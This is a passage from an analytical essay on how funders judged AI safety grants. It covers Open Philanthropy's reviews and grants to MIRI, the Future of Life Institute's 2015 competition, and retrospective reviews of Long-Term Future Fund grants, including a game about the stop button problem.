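Beckstead asked Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, to predict the reviews before they came in. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Soares thought reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If he was right, the reviews had a likelihood ratio near 1, and a funder should not have changed its mind because of them.

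Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, published the forecasts, which he described as rough. They can be set against what happened:

| Subject of the paper | Forecast chance of "good" from an outside reviewer | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that respect logical relations | 20% | Neither outside reviewer excited by it |
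| Learning patterns from delayed answers | 8% | One found gaps in the proofs; the other thought it added very little |
| A Bayesian theory of approximation (draft) | 25% | Very mixed |
| Software that reasons about itself | 10% | Technically impressive |

Soares believed the research was valuable, so his forecasts can serve as estimates of how likely a valuable paper was to get a good review. He gave the paper on logical relations a 20% chance, so a valuable paper of this kind would get a lukewarm or bad review 80% of the time. Even if worthless papers always got such reviews, the likelihood ratio would be 0.8, and the odds that the research was valuable should fall by only a fifth. For the paper on delayed answers, the odds should fall by at most 8%. On these figures, MIRI was right that bad reviews from outsiders meant little.

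The same figures are not a reason to dismiss the advisers' doubts. Soares gave the paper on logical relations a 45% chance, and the one on self-reasoning software a 50% chance, that an adviser would call it good progress by MIRI's own standards. An unfavourable opinion from an adviser could therefore roughly halve the odds. In the comments on MIRI's 2016 fundraising appeal, Soares later explained that he had meant, more broadly, that the papers gave any reader little evidence about MIRI's output, and that the advisers would have needed to discuss the details with MIRI to see why the papers mattered. He was surprised that Open Philanthropy gave the advisers' reviews so much weight.

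Most of Soares's forecasts came true, but that doesn't show that the research was good. He had already seen a conference's reviews of one of the papers, and anyone who had read them could have predicted a cool reception whether the work was valuable or worthless. He was also wrong about technical flaws, which referees can check fairly reliably. He had said he would be quite surprised if they found serious ones, but one reviewer wrote that gaps in the proofs, though probably repairable, left the paper's results unestablished. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications.

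If MIRI's claim is right, people who talked with it at length should think better of the work. The evidence is mixed. Christiano knew the problems best and was the most favourable, but Dewey had worked with MIRI before, spent his 100 hours, and was not persuaded. Soares blamed himself for much of this. When Dewey wrote down his understanding midway through the review, he and Soares found that they had been misunderstanding each other on many points. Gregory Lewis, who debated the review with Soares in the comments on MIRI's appeal, thought a simpler explanation was that the research was not very good. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, and said that blaming the reviewers' lack of understanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

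In reply to the prediction, Open Philanthropy said it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, which included talking at length with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers. This is a fair reason for running the review, but it doesn't make the results more informative. It might have helped to ask the same reviewers to rate some older theoretical papers from outside their specialities, a few of which had later proved important, without telling them which. Their ratings would have given at least a rough idea of how often such readers miss valuable work that is framed in an unfamiliar way.

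### One enthusiastic reviewer

When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it called the reviews generally negative but pointed out that two of the criticised papers had led directly to logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no bettor with realistic computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

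In October 2017, about a year after the first grant, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It acted sooner than it had expected, largely because a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated them highly. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. Its advisers' combined opinions still left it sceptical that the research was valuable, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made other grants in the field by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

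The first grant had little to do with this discovery. MIRI had the logical induction result before it received the $500,000 and held more than a year's spending in reserve, so it would almost certainly have written the result up anyway. A new reader changed the funder's mind, and a funder can pay someone to read existing work without also funding a year of research.

Lewis and Carl Shulman disagreed about the value of MIRI's research, and they bet on Open Philanthropy's next opinion of it. Lewis had staked $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next review would not be more favourable about the research. He lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

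How much the new review should have changed Open Philanthropy's view depends partly on how many people it had asked. Suppose a researcher of this standing would praise valuable work half the time and worthless work a tenth of the time. Praise from the only person asked then has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the funder asks five such people and hears only that at least one was enthusiastic, the ratio drops to about 2.4, barely above the 2.25 that the invented funder needed. If it knows that only one of the five was enthusiastic, the ratio is about 0.5, and the funder should become less confident in the work.

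Open Philanthropy did not report how many suitable people had seen the work and not been impressed. Most of the 2016 reviewers had read only the weaker earlier papers, so their reactions shouldn't count as judgments of logical induction, and the new review deserved more weight than this sum suggests. Open Philanthropy also drew only a modest conclusion from the new review. It did not claim that the research would probably succeed, and a small chance of great value can be enough for a hits-based funder.

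### When many judges count as two

The single reviewer's weight also depends on how much the earlier ones deserved as a group. Suppose that n judges rate a project, that their errors are of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. Then the average of their ratings is as accurate as the average from

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. If ρ is zero, eight judges count as eight. If it is 0.5, they count as 8/4.5, or about 1.8, and adding any number of similar judges would never bring the total above 2. A ninth judge whose errors were independent of the others' would raise it to 2.8, provided that the funder weighted the opinions correctly. One truly independent reader can therefore deserve more than half as much weight as eight who tend to make the same mistakes.

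Nobody measured ρ for MIRI's reviewers, and it can't be inferred from their agreement, because good judges also agree when they are all right. But there are reasons to think it was well above zero. The outside reviewers had all learned what good work looks like from academic computer science. One, quoted by Soares, wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". If those sensibilities are a poor guide to foundational work on AI, all eight reviewers would have erred in the same direction. The four advisers, as MIRI noted, had also recently co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed a different set of problems to work on. Their shared doubts about MIRI's agenda may have been correct, but a funder should not count them as four independent findings.

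The 2017 reviewer was not fully independent either. Open Philanthropy gave the review extra weight because one of its own advisers respected the reviewer, and the reviewer already cared about AI safety. MIRI proposed longer conversations as a remedy, but a judge who spends months with a research group may come to understand its work better and also to share its mistakes. Christiano, the adviser who knew the subject best, occasionally collaborated with MIRI.

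### Larger grants and less to inspect

While Open Philanthropy was deciding on the renewal, MIRI was changing its research. In December, MIRI (2017) announced that it was exploring new directions and hiring software engineers, while continuing its work on agent foundations. The new work became its main focus and remained so until 2020. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described the central aim as a new basis for AI, designed from the start to be understandable, as an alternative to the methods that train today's neural networks. MIRI did not plan to release the technical details soon. It acknowledged that the case for its progress so far rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

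So the evidence that had persuaded Open Philanthropy in 2017 concerned work that was ceasing to be MIRI's priority, and outside experts could not review what replaced it. The grants continued to grow:

| Year | Amount | Period | What decided the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff judgement after a review by 12 experts |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Staff judgement, largely after one new outside review |
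| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |

The 2019 figure includes a later addition to the $2,112,500 that MIRI (2019) first announced. Because the grants overlapped, Open Philanthropy's support rose from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $4.4 million a year in 2020 and 2021. That was roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget (MIRI 2020).

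Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how staff and trusted outside advisers voted on grants. They read material that the grantees had submitted, discussed it, and each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget among several organisations. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals, hoping to make its decisions less idiosyncratic. Averaging cancels out individual quirks but leaves the errors that members share, and Open Philanthropy called the members "a small set of close-in people". It acknowledged that it was not vetting these organisations as closely as it would ideally like, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. A donor who took the larger grants as a sign that MIRI's research was going well would have been making that mistake.

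The deeper reassessment planned in 2016 was due in about 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) says only that the funder saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and that the committee had set the amount. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant, and cited no new research result, good or bad, for either grant.

### What became of the research

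In December 2020, eight months after MIRI announced its largest grant, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Two years earlier, MIRI had written that nobody involved expected the work to fail soon, so even people with full access to it had misjudged its prospects.

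MIRI's announcement that its project had failed is the clearest assessment of the work, and it is credible because a research group has little to gain from announcing its own failure. But it was hard to learn from, because Soares was unsure whether his team had carried out the project badly, the problem was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. A funder might back another team to pursue the same idea if Soares's team was at fault, but should avoid the idea if the theory was wrong. Outsiders could not investigate because MIRI had published so little of the work. Some MIRI staff also still hoped to rescue the project.

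The failure also did not settle whether agent foundations, the research that the experts had reviewed in 2016, was promising. MIRI had kept a team working on it throughout. But the two lines of research were related, and MIRI had said in 2018 that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the newer work either. A sceptic could therefore take the failure as weak evidence against both.

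In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. It said it now thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the public and politicians were more receptive to its warnings than it had expected. It wanted governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In June 2024 it parted with its agent foundations team because Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI still praised the team's research as a true attempt at a crucial problem. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for over a month and had not yet secured a grant.

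The research is continuing at Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant (lead author on the logical induction paper) among the members of a group that will continue in the spirit of MIRI's team and plans to hire. MIRI has become harder to judge by its record. In the discussion of its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) told a prospective donor that its next projects would differ from anything it had tried before, so its past offered little guidance. The partial exception was its recent book for the general public, which at least showed that it could succeed at something new.

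### Whether anything settled the 2016 judgement

By 2024 MIRI's leaders had come to expect little from agent foundations, as Open Philanthropy's advisers had in 2016, but for a different reason. The advisers doubted that the problems needed solving. MIRI's leaders still thought that humanity understood far too little to build advanced AI safely, but no longer expected researchers to learn enough in time. One would expect the team to close on either view, so its closure can't show which is right.

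Defenders of the advisers can point out that deep learning produced today's most capable AI systems well within the advisers' 20 years. This bears out the condition in their forecast, but not their conclusion that MIRI's research would then be of little use. To test that conclusion, one would need to know whether developers can make such systems safe without the kind of theory MIRI wanted. The advisers were right if developers manage it, but a failure would not prove them wrong, because it might have some other cause and the theory might not have prevented it.

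The best evidence in MIRI's favour is its logical induction result. The outside reviewers thought the research directions of MIRI's earlier papers were unlikely to be productive, yet those papers had already led to this result, which a leading researcher admired. The reviewers therefore seem to have been too pessimistic about whether the work would produce good mathematics. But the main dispute was not about mathematical quality, since an elegant theorem can still be irrelevant to safety, and most of the advisers remained sceptical after logical induction.

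Both sides learned something about why they disagreed. Soares traced most of the difference to two questions: how hard it is to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how much basic research can influence which kind of AI is developed first. Referees cannot answer either question by reading a paper on mathematical probability. Open Philanthropy could have learned this much about the disagreement from the conversations and the review, before it paid for any research.

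Open Philanthropy reduced its first grant to MIRI because of the 2016 review and increased the second because of the 2017 review. Both reviews were opinions about work that MIRI had done before the first grant. The 2019 and 2020 grants, which totaled over $10 million, were based on votes rather than findings. They may still have been good bets, but they showed very little about whether the 2016 judgement was right.

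## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants competition

MIRI was also among the winners of a 2015 competition run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the first to offer mainstream academics money specifically for AI safety. Open Philanthropy paid for part of it and published an assessment a year and a half later. Open Philanthropy had studied MIRI for months, but it judged the competition's 37 projects mainly from counts, progress reports and quick impressions, as most funders do with small grants.

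In January 2015 FLI, then a nonprofit run by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, and Elon Musk pledged $10 million. FLI offered about $6 million of this in a first round. In its call, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, it sought work too speculative or unfashionable for ordinary funders, and accepted a high risk of failure if the potential benefit was large. Nearly 300 teams applied. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. Nick Bostrom's policy research centre at Oxford would get $1.5 million, and other teams would study how AI systems can learn human preferences, who is liable when they cause harm, and how people can keep control of autonomous weapons. FLI planned to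 spend Musk's remaining $4 million on whichever areas came to look most promising, so it meant the first round partly as exploration.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it saw more good proposals than Musk's money would cover. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that it wanted both the extra research and a successful first competition, so that talented applicants would not lose interest in safety. It planned to track publications and conference talks, but did not expect to be able to say with confidence how well the projects were succeeding, because the full benefits depended on the long-term growth of the field.

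### Forty-three papers and 87 workshops

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports FLI's totals of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety. These totals are a much poorer guide to the value of the research.

The 87 workshops are those that grantees "organized and/or participated in", so the total includes any workshop where a grantee spoke, even if it would have taken place anyway. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report*, the grants paid for 15. FLI's list of grantees' talks includes a few from April to June 2015, before FLI announced the awards.

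The papers have similar problems. FLI's list of 43 includes a working paper and two technical reports, one of them from 2013. Most projects were due to start in September 2015, but at least six other papers appeared at conferences in January or February 2016. Papers take months to write and review, so the researchers had probably done much of the work on those six before the money arrived.

The annual report also matches papers to grants. Three grants, to Benja Fallenstein at MIRI, Stefano Ermon at Stanford and Francesca Rossi, produced 14 papers, a third of the total. About half of the 37 grants produced none. Some of those paid for conferences or teaching, which shouldn't be judged by papers. Another grant that produced no papers went to Paul Christiano, to study how an AI system could act as its human operator would have chosen.

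Counting papers also gives each one the same weight. Fallenstein's six papers include the logical induction paper and two of the earlier papers that did not impress Open Philanthropy's reviewers.

### The funder's impressions

Open Philanthropy also sorted most of the projects by how promising they seemed:

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's impression in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
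| 9 | It might have funded them itself, and they probably needed the competition |
| 6 | Policy and strategy work it probably would not have funded; some might have happened anyway |
| 8 | Run by people in the effective altruism community, who might well have done similar work anyway |
| 2 | A rationality training centre and its summer school, both of which it had since funded directly |

If these groups do not overlap, they cover 29 projects and leave eight undescribed. Daniel Dewey chose the best four. He had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, so he knew the projects but was not a detached judge. Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth, and Dewey had relatively low confidence in his judgements of the top 13.

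These assessments are also largely forecasts. Someone who says that a project might have deserved direct funding is making the same kind of judgement that funders make before a grant, with a little more information. And a project can help the field grow, by bringing in students or making the subject respectable, even if its own research produces nothing useful.

The evidence most relevant to Open Philanthropy's money is its review of about eight projects that were below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. It read their first-year reports and thought six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But the grantees wrote those reports themselves, for a funder that paid them one year at a time. Most competent teams can complete a year of planned work whether or not the idea behind it is good, so the likelihood ratio of a satisfactory report is probably close to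 1.

The sample is also small. Even if "fairly well" were a precise measurement, six out of eight projects would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%. Open Philanthropy gave no comparable figure for the projects above the cut-off. If those had done no better, the panel's ranking would have looked uninformative and a larger budget next time would have looked attractive.

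### Which projects the money caused

In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought that, without its grant, the competition would have been very unlikely to fund the eight extra proposals. By 2017 it was less sure, because FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other budgets. FLI had already pushed budgets down by telling finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Many three-year projects ended up with around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost.

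A small invented example shows why this matters. A panel has $600,000 and four good proposals, each asking for $200,000. A second funder adds $200,000, and the panel funds all four. Projects A, B and C each do 4 points of good, and D, which the panel ranked last, does 10. Meanwhile a foundation outside the competition pays for project E, which does 2. The total is 24 points. The second funder's contribution depends on what would have happened without it:

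| Without the second funder | Total good | Effect of its grant |
|---|---|---|
| The panel rejects D | 14 | 10 |
| The panel gives all four $150,000, and each does 5% less good | 22.9 | 1.1 |
| The panel rejects D, and the outside foundation funds D instead of E | 22 | 2 |

If $200,000 would have done 3 points of good elsewhere, the grant was a good one only in the first case, but the funder sees the same excellent project in all three. In the third case, D's success is no evidence in favour of the grant, because D would have gone ahead without it. The grant instead allows E to go ahead, and is worth 2 points whether D succeeds or fails.

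In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some winners would have found money elsewhere without the competition, but did not consider this a major concern, partly because it also cared about the competition as a whole. Some grantees did have several supporters. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which together would pay for a part-time researcher for a little over a year.

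The question about budgets depends on what the panel would have done with $6 million in June 2015, which waiting longer would not have revealed. FLI could easily have recorded this by asking the panel to choose the winners and set their budgets using Musk's money alone before allocating the rest. But Open Philanthropy had told FLI in May to expect at least $1 million more.

Open Philanthropy could trace the effect of its advice more easily than the effect of its money. Its adviser Dario Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of them won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that those four would have been eliminated in the first round without him. The four winners used money that could have gone to other applicants, so Amodei's contribution was the difference in value between them and the proposals they displaced.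 Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been worth the money but was less confident that it had been worth his time.

The competition's effects on the wider field are even harder to isolate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the winners, pressed the US National Science Foundation to include similar language in a call for proposals. An official there had contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, which came before the competition. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link between the competition and a US defence research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence of this. The conference, the letter, Musk's pledge and the competition all came within a few months, and nobody can now separate their effects. Open Philanthropy concluded that its own money had probably added relatively little to benefits of this kind.

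### Existing work under a safety label

The competition left Open Philanthropy somewhat more worried about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy did not say how many of the 37 it had in mind, or which ones.

Counting papers would not identify relabelled projects, and might make them look better than the rest. A team continuing an existing line of work already has methods, data and half-finished drafts, whereas a team starting on a new problem may need a year to work out what to ask. Suppose that after 18 months, 60% of relabelled projects and 40% of new ones have published something. A publication then lowers the odds that a project is new by a third, so a funder who rewards early papers will tend to renew the projects that its money changed least.

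Funders can learn only a little from reading the papers. FLI described one by Bai and Russell as an optimisation that lets artificial agents look further ahead. That sounds like an improvement in capability, which FLI's call for proposals excluded, but it could also be a necessary step in a safety project. To judge the grant's effect, a reader would have to know what the researchers would have written without it.

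The applications contained better evidence. FLI had asked finalists to explain how their proposals fitted into their current research and to list their current and pending funding. A reviewer could have compared these answers with the applicants' recent papers before FLI awarded any grants. Open Philanthropy learned something useful about relabelling, but it could have learned much of it from the proposals, without paying for the research.

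Grants for relabelled work can still be worthwhile. Open Philanthropy wanted more mainstream researchers to take safety seriously, and a professor who describes familiar work on reliability as safety research may go on to attend safety workshops and send students into the field. The funder is then paying for a change in the professor's interests, and should look for that change in later projects and students. If the professor drops the label when the money runs out, the grant has achieved little.

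The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), which set out the rules for FLI's second round of grants, includes a frequently asked question from an imaginary applicant hoping to repackage a mainstream research programme. FLI called this "fishing for money" and said it would neither fund such proposals nor renew any it had funded by mistake.

### The record since 2017

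Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects in its assessment, to protect their reputations. Outsiders therefore cannot compare its ranking with what happened later, but they can see who received further funding. In May 2017, a month after the assessment, Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $1,337,600 over four years for research by Percy Liang, one of the 2015 winners, and about three graduate students. It later gave another $1.5 million. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists Ermon and Owain Evans, who had also won in 2015, among the ten winners of FLI's second round. MIRI's later grants from Open Philanthropy were far larger.

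Further funding is weak evidence that the early ranking was right, because it often rests on the same kind of opinion. Open Philanthropy based its 2017 award on two advisers' reviews of a new proposal, and its write-up, *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, did not mention the competition. A renewal would depend on the advisers' opinion of the work and on how well the work brought students into the field, which a funder can at least check by counting the students who stay. Liang expected to make progress that experiments could verify, on problems such as getting AI systems to recognise what they don't know, but the effect on catastrophic risk would be "much harder to evaluate".

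Even Open Philanthropy, which knows its own ranking, could not test it well with 37 projects. Suppose four of them eventually prove to be hits, and three of those are among the 13 it liked best. This would be only weak evidence of good judgement, because someone who picked 13 projects at random would do at least as well about one time in nine.

There is also little sign that FLI followed its plan to let the first round guide the second. It limited the second round to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. FLI said this was because the field had grown and many of the newcomers were working on shorter-term problems. That may have been a good reason, but it was unrelated to which of the 2015 projects had succeeded. FLI had plenty of proposals to choose from, since 181 teams asked for $47 million and it awarded $2 million, according to the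 Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019).

So the later record gives little reason to revise the ranking or to trust it more. The current prominence of some winners is also weak evidence about the ranking, because several were eminent before they applied. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Manuela Veloso was a past president, and Rossi was president of a leading international AI conference. Some of the less established researchers were likely to succeed anyway. If each of 37 project leaders had a 10% chance of producing celebrated work in the following decade without the grant, there was a 98% chance that at least one would.

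Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, is the most famous person connected with the competition. Open Philanthropy suggested in 2017 that its grant might have increased his engagement with AI safety, but it had little confidence in this, and he was already advising Open Philanthropy when he reviewed the applications. A fairer test would follow all 37 winners and compare them with the applicants who narrowly missed out. Only FLI and its partners could run this test, because the rejected proposals are confidential.

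## The Long-Term Future Fund's grants, examined afterwards

The Future of Life Institute's 37 grants were too few to show how often grants of this kind succeed. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than twenty times as many before it closed in 2026. Its managers therefore had many more results to learn from, and because they were always deciding on new grants, they could use what they learned. The fund belonged to EA Funds, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money.

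Nick Beckstead, who also led Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, ran the fund at first. He gave mostly to established organisations and explained little. From late 2018 a new team that included Oliver Habryka made more grants, which were generally more speculative, and published longer explanations. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) includes a second grant to Ought, a nonprofit testing alignment ideas in real applications. The team had made the first about five months earlier, in its previous round, and said its reasoning was largely unchanged. It also wanted to make Ought less dependent on its two main funders. These may have been good reasons, but the team does not seem to have learned anything from the first grant that affected the second.

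### What a quick search could find

In 2021 Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed the grants that the new team had made in November 2018 and April 2019. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere looked each of them up on Google and on two web forums where much of this community publishes, and contacted only a few people directly. He was aiming for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 into five classes:

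| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

Sempere kept most of his individual assessments private, partly because a wrong one could harm someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He published two as examples, including one of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after sharing the credit with Miles's other supporters. He rated the grant more successful than expected,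 but that rating rests on an early measure. He thought the grant's value depended mainly on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he could not measure.

The other example was a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept it open until 2020, when it began to support itself, and that it was now running 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, and thought the case for Kocherga's impact had changed little in three years. So the funder had learned that the centre could survive, but almost nothing about how much good it did.

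### One table, several success rates

The six grants that Sempere could not judge have a large effect on the success rate. If a success is any grant that did at least as well as expected, his figures give these rates:

| Way of counting | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| By money, unknowns counted as failures | $325,750 of $803,650 | 41% |
| By number, unknowns counted as failures | 11 of 23 | 48% |
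| By number, unknowns left out | 11 of 17 | 65% |
| By number, unknowns counted as successes | 17 of 23 | 74% |

Sempere gave "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than any of these, but did not show how he calculated it. Adding the five omitted grants as failures would give 39%. Counting only the grants that beat expectations as successes, out of the 17 he could judge, would give 35%.

The unknown grants were also larger than the others, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000. Sempere was at first inclined to take a grantee's silence as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that several silent grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find, or hard for outsiders to understand.

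The more often successful grantees are silent, the less a grantee's silence should lower a funder's opinion of the grant. Suppose that a fifth of successful grantees and two-fifths of unsuccessful ones leave no public trace. Silence then halves the odds that a grant succeeded. If those odds were even beforehand, about two of the six silent grants succeeded, which would make the overall success rate 57%. The fund could have improved this estimate by asking the six grantees what they did with the money.

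Readers also disagreed about what a good success rate is. Sempere found his figure intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. One reader's first reaction was that a fund with so many successes could not be taking enough risk. Another noticed that good and bad surprises were about equally common and concluded that the fund's expectations had been accurate. A donor could use the same table to argue for safer grants, riskier grants or no change.

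One problem is that the classes rate each grant against what people expected of it. Sempere explained in a later discussion that he had asked whether each project achieved the purpose in the fund's published rationale, or something similarly valuable. By that standard, a modest workshop that takes place as planned rates higher than an ambitious research project that achieves half its aims, even if the research is worth far more.

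The review's most usable finding is that grantees with experience of the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. A fund could favour such people, but there are two reasons for caution. Experienced people tend to be more visible online, so a reviewer who relies on searches will find more of their work. They are also more likely to have continued without the grant. Sempere also thought researchers with clearly defined plans had done better, but admitted that he might be calling plans vague because they had failed. Someone who read the private version found few real surprises and thought regular readers of the two forums could have guessed most of the results.

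### Estimating a rare hit rate

Even an accurate success rate would be weak evidence about hits-based giving, which relies on rare successes to make up for many failures. Sempere's top class includes every grant that beat expectations, whether by a little or a factor of a thousand. One reader pointed out that a single grant could account for 99% of the total value without changing anything in the table, and that this grant could even be among those that did worse than hoped. Another wanted a separate class for results far beyond expectations, and thought a grant to the note-taking tool Roam might belong there.

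Suppose Sempere had added this class and found no grants that belonged in it. If 5% of the fund's grants are hits, a sample of 23 has a 31% chance (0.95²³) of containing none. If only 2% are hits, the chance is 63% (0.98²³), which is only about twice as high. Finding exactly one hit would be even less informative, since the chance of that is 37% at the higher rate and 29% at the lower.

At an average of $42,000 a grant, the fund spends about $840,000 for each hit if its hit rate is 5%, and $2.1 million if it is 2%. A donor who thinks a hit is worth $1.5 million should give to the fund if the rate is 5% but not if it is 2%, and 23 grants are too few to show which rate is correct.

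A hundred grants would be much more informative. The probability of no hits would be 0.6% at the higher rate and 13% at the lower, a ratio of about 22. The expected number of hits among all 820 grants would be about 41 at the higher rate and 16 at the lower, so chance would rarely make one rate look like the other.

These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every hit. If the reviewer misses half of them, the ratio for a hundred grants without an apparent hit falls from 22 to less than 5. False hits are just as damaging. A reviewer who mistakes 2% of ordinary grants for hits will find about 16 false hits among the 820 grants, as many as there are real ones if the true rate is 2%. Reviewing more grants reduces random error in the estimate but doesn't correct for the reviewer's misjudgements.

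### A $100,000 video game

Three years after Sempere's review, Nicolae's *Review of Past Grants* (2024) looked up the results of some of EA Funds' grants and highlighted one from the Long-Term Future Fund. In July 2022, the fund had given Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building a capable AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae found no mention of the game outside EA Funds' website. Nicolae added that Miles's videos already explained the problem clearly, and that $100,000 could have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children.

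Critics of the post replied that a fund which expects most of its grants to fail will always have made some that look foolish in hindsight. One conspicuous failure is almost no evidence about how well such a fund chooses, because even a fund that chose well would have one. Nicolae also reported many similar cases, including independent researchers who had published no papers. These would be better evidence if they came from a fair sample, but Nicolae did not list them.

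The manager who was the application's main evaluator agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, though the developer might still release something. The manager would probably not make the grant again, partly because of the lack of good results and partly because money was scarcer than in 2022, when donations connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had helped to make funding so plentiful that good projects were hard to find. Scarcer money might have ruled out the grant anyway, so it is unclear how much the manager learned from the failure. The manager also described failure as the default outcome for early entrepreneurial projects, so this one was not very surprising.

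The developer had not released the game, so the grant also produced no evidence about whether games are a good way to interest people in AI safety. At most, it provided a little evidence about how often small studios finish what they propose.

### Did Universal Paperclips change anyone's mind?

The fund already had better evidence about games from one it had not funded. In *Universal Paperclips*, a free online game from 2017, the player is an AI that makes paperclips and eventually turns everything in the universe into them. More than 450,000 people played it in its first 11 days. In the discussion of Nicolae's post, another of the fund's managers called the game popular, enjoyable and faithful to the ideas behind it. But the manager knew of nobody who had gone into technical safety research because of it, and of no policy or important writing that built on it, and concluded that it had almost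 no traceable long-term effect. The manager expected most applicants to make worse games or never finish them, and so had become more sceptical of the whole genre.

A commenter replying in the same discussion reached the opposite conclusion. They knew several people who said they had discovered AI safety ideas through the game, and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000. Another had played the game six to twelve months before reading the book that persuaded them to prioritize AI risk, and thought the game had made the book's ideas easier to absorb. A third compared the game to advertising, which companies pay for even though hardly anyone can name an ad that changed their mind.

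They all accepted that the game was popular, and nobody disputed its quality. They disagreed about its effects, which none of them had measured. The manager and the writer of the reply relied on what acquaintances had happened to mention, while the other two offered one player's own experience and an analogy. Suppose five players took up safety research because of the game, and each had a 10% chance of mentioning this to a particular manager. There would still be a 59% chance that the manager heard of no such case, so hearing of none is only weak evidence that none exist. The opposing evidence is not strong either, because someone who says a game introduced them to an idea might soon have met it elsewhere anyway.

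The writer who defended the game suggested adding a question about it to a survey of people in the field. The answers would not have settled how much the game contributed to anyone's decision, but they would have provided a count rather than a few people's recollections. The fund could have asked such a question before it spent $100,000 on another game.

### Milestones and follow-up

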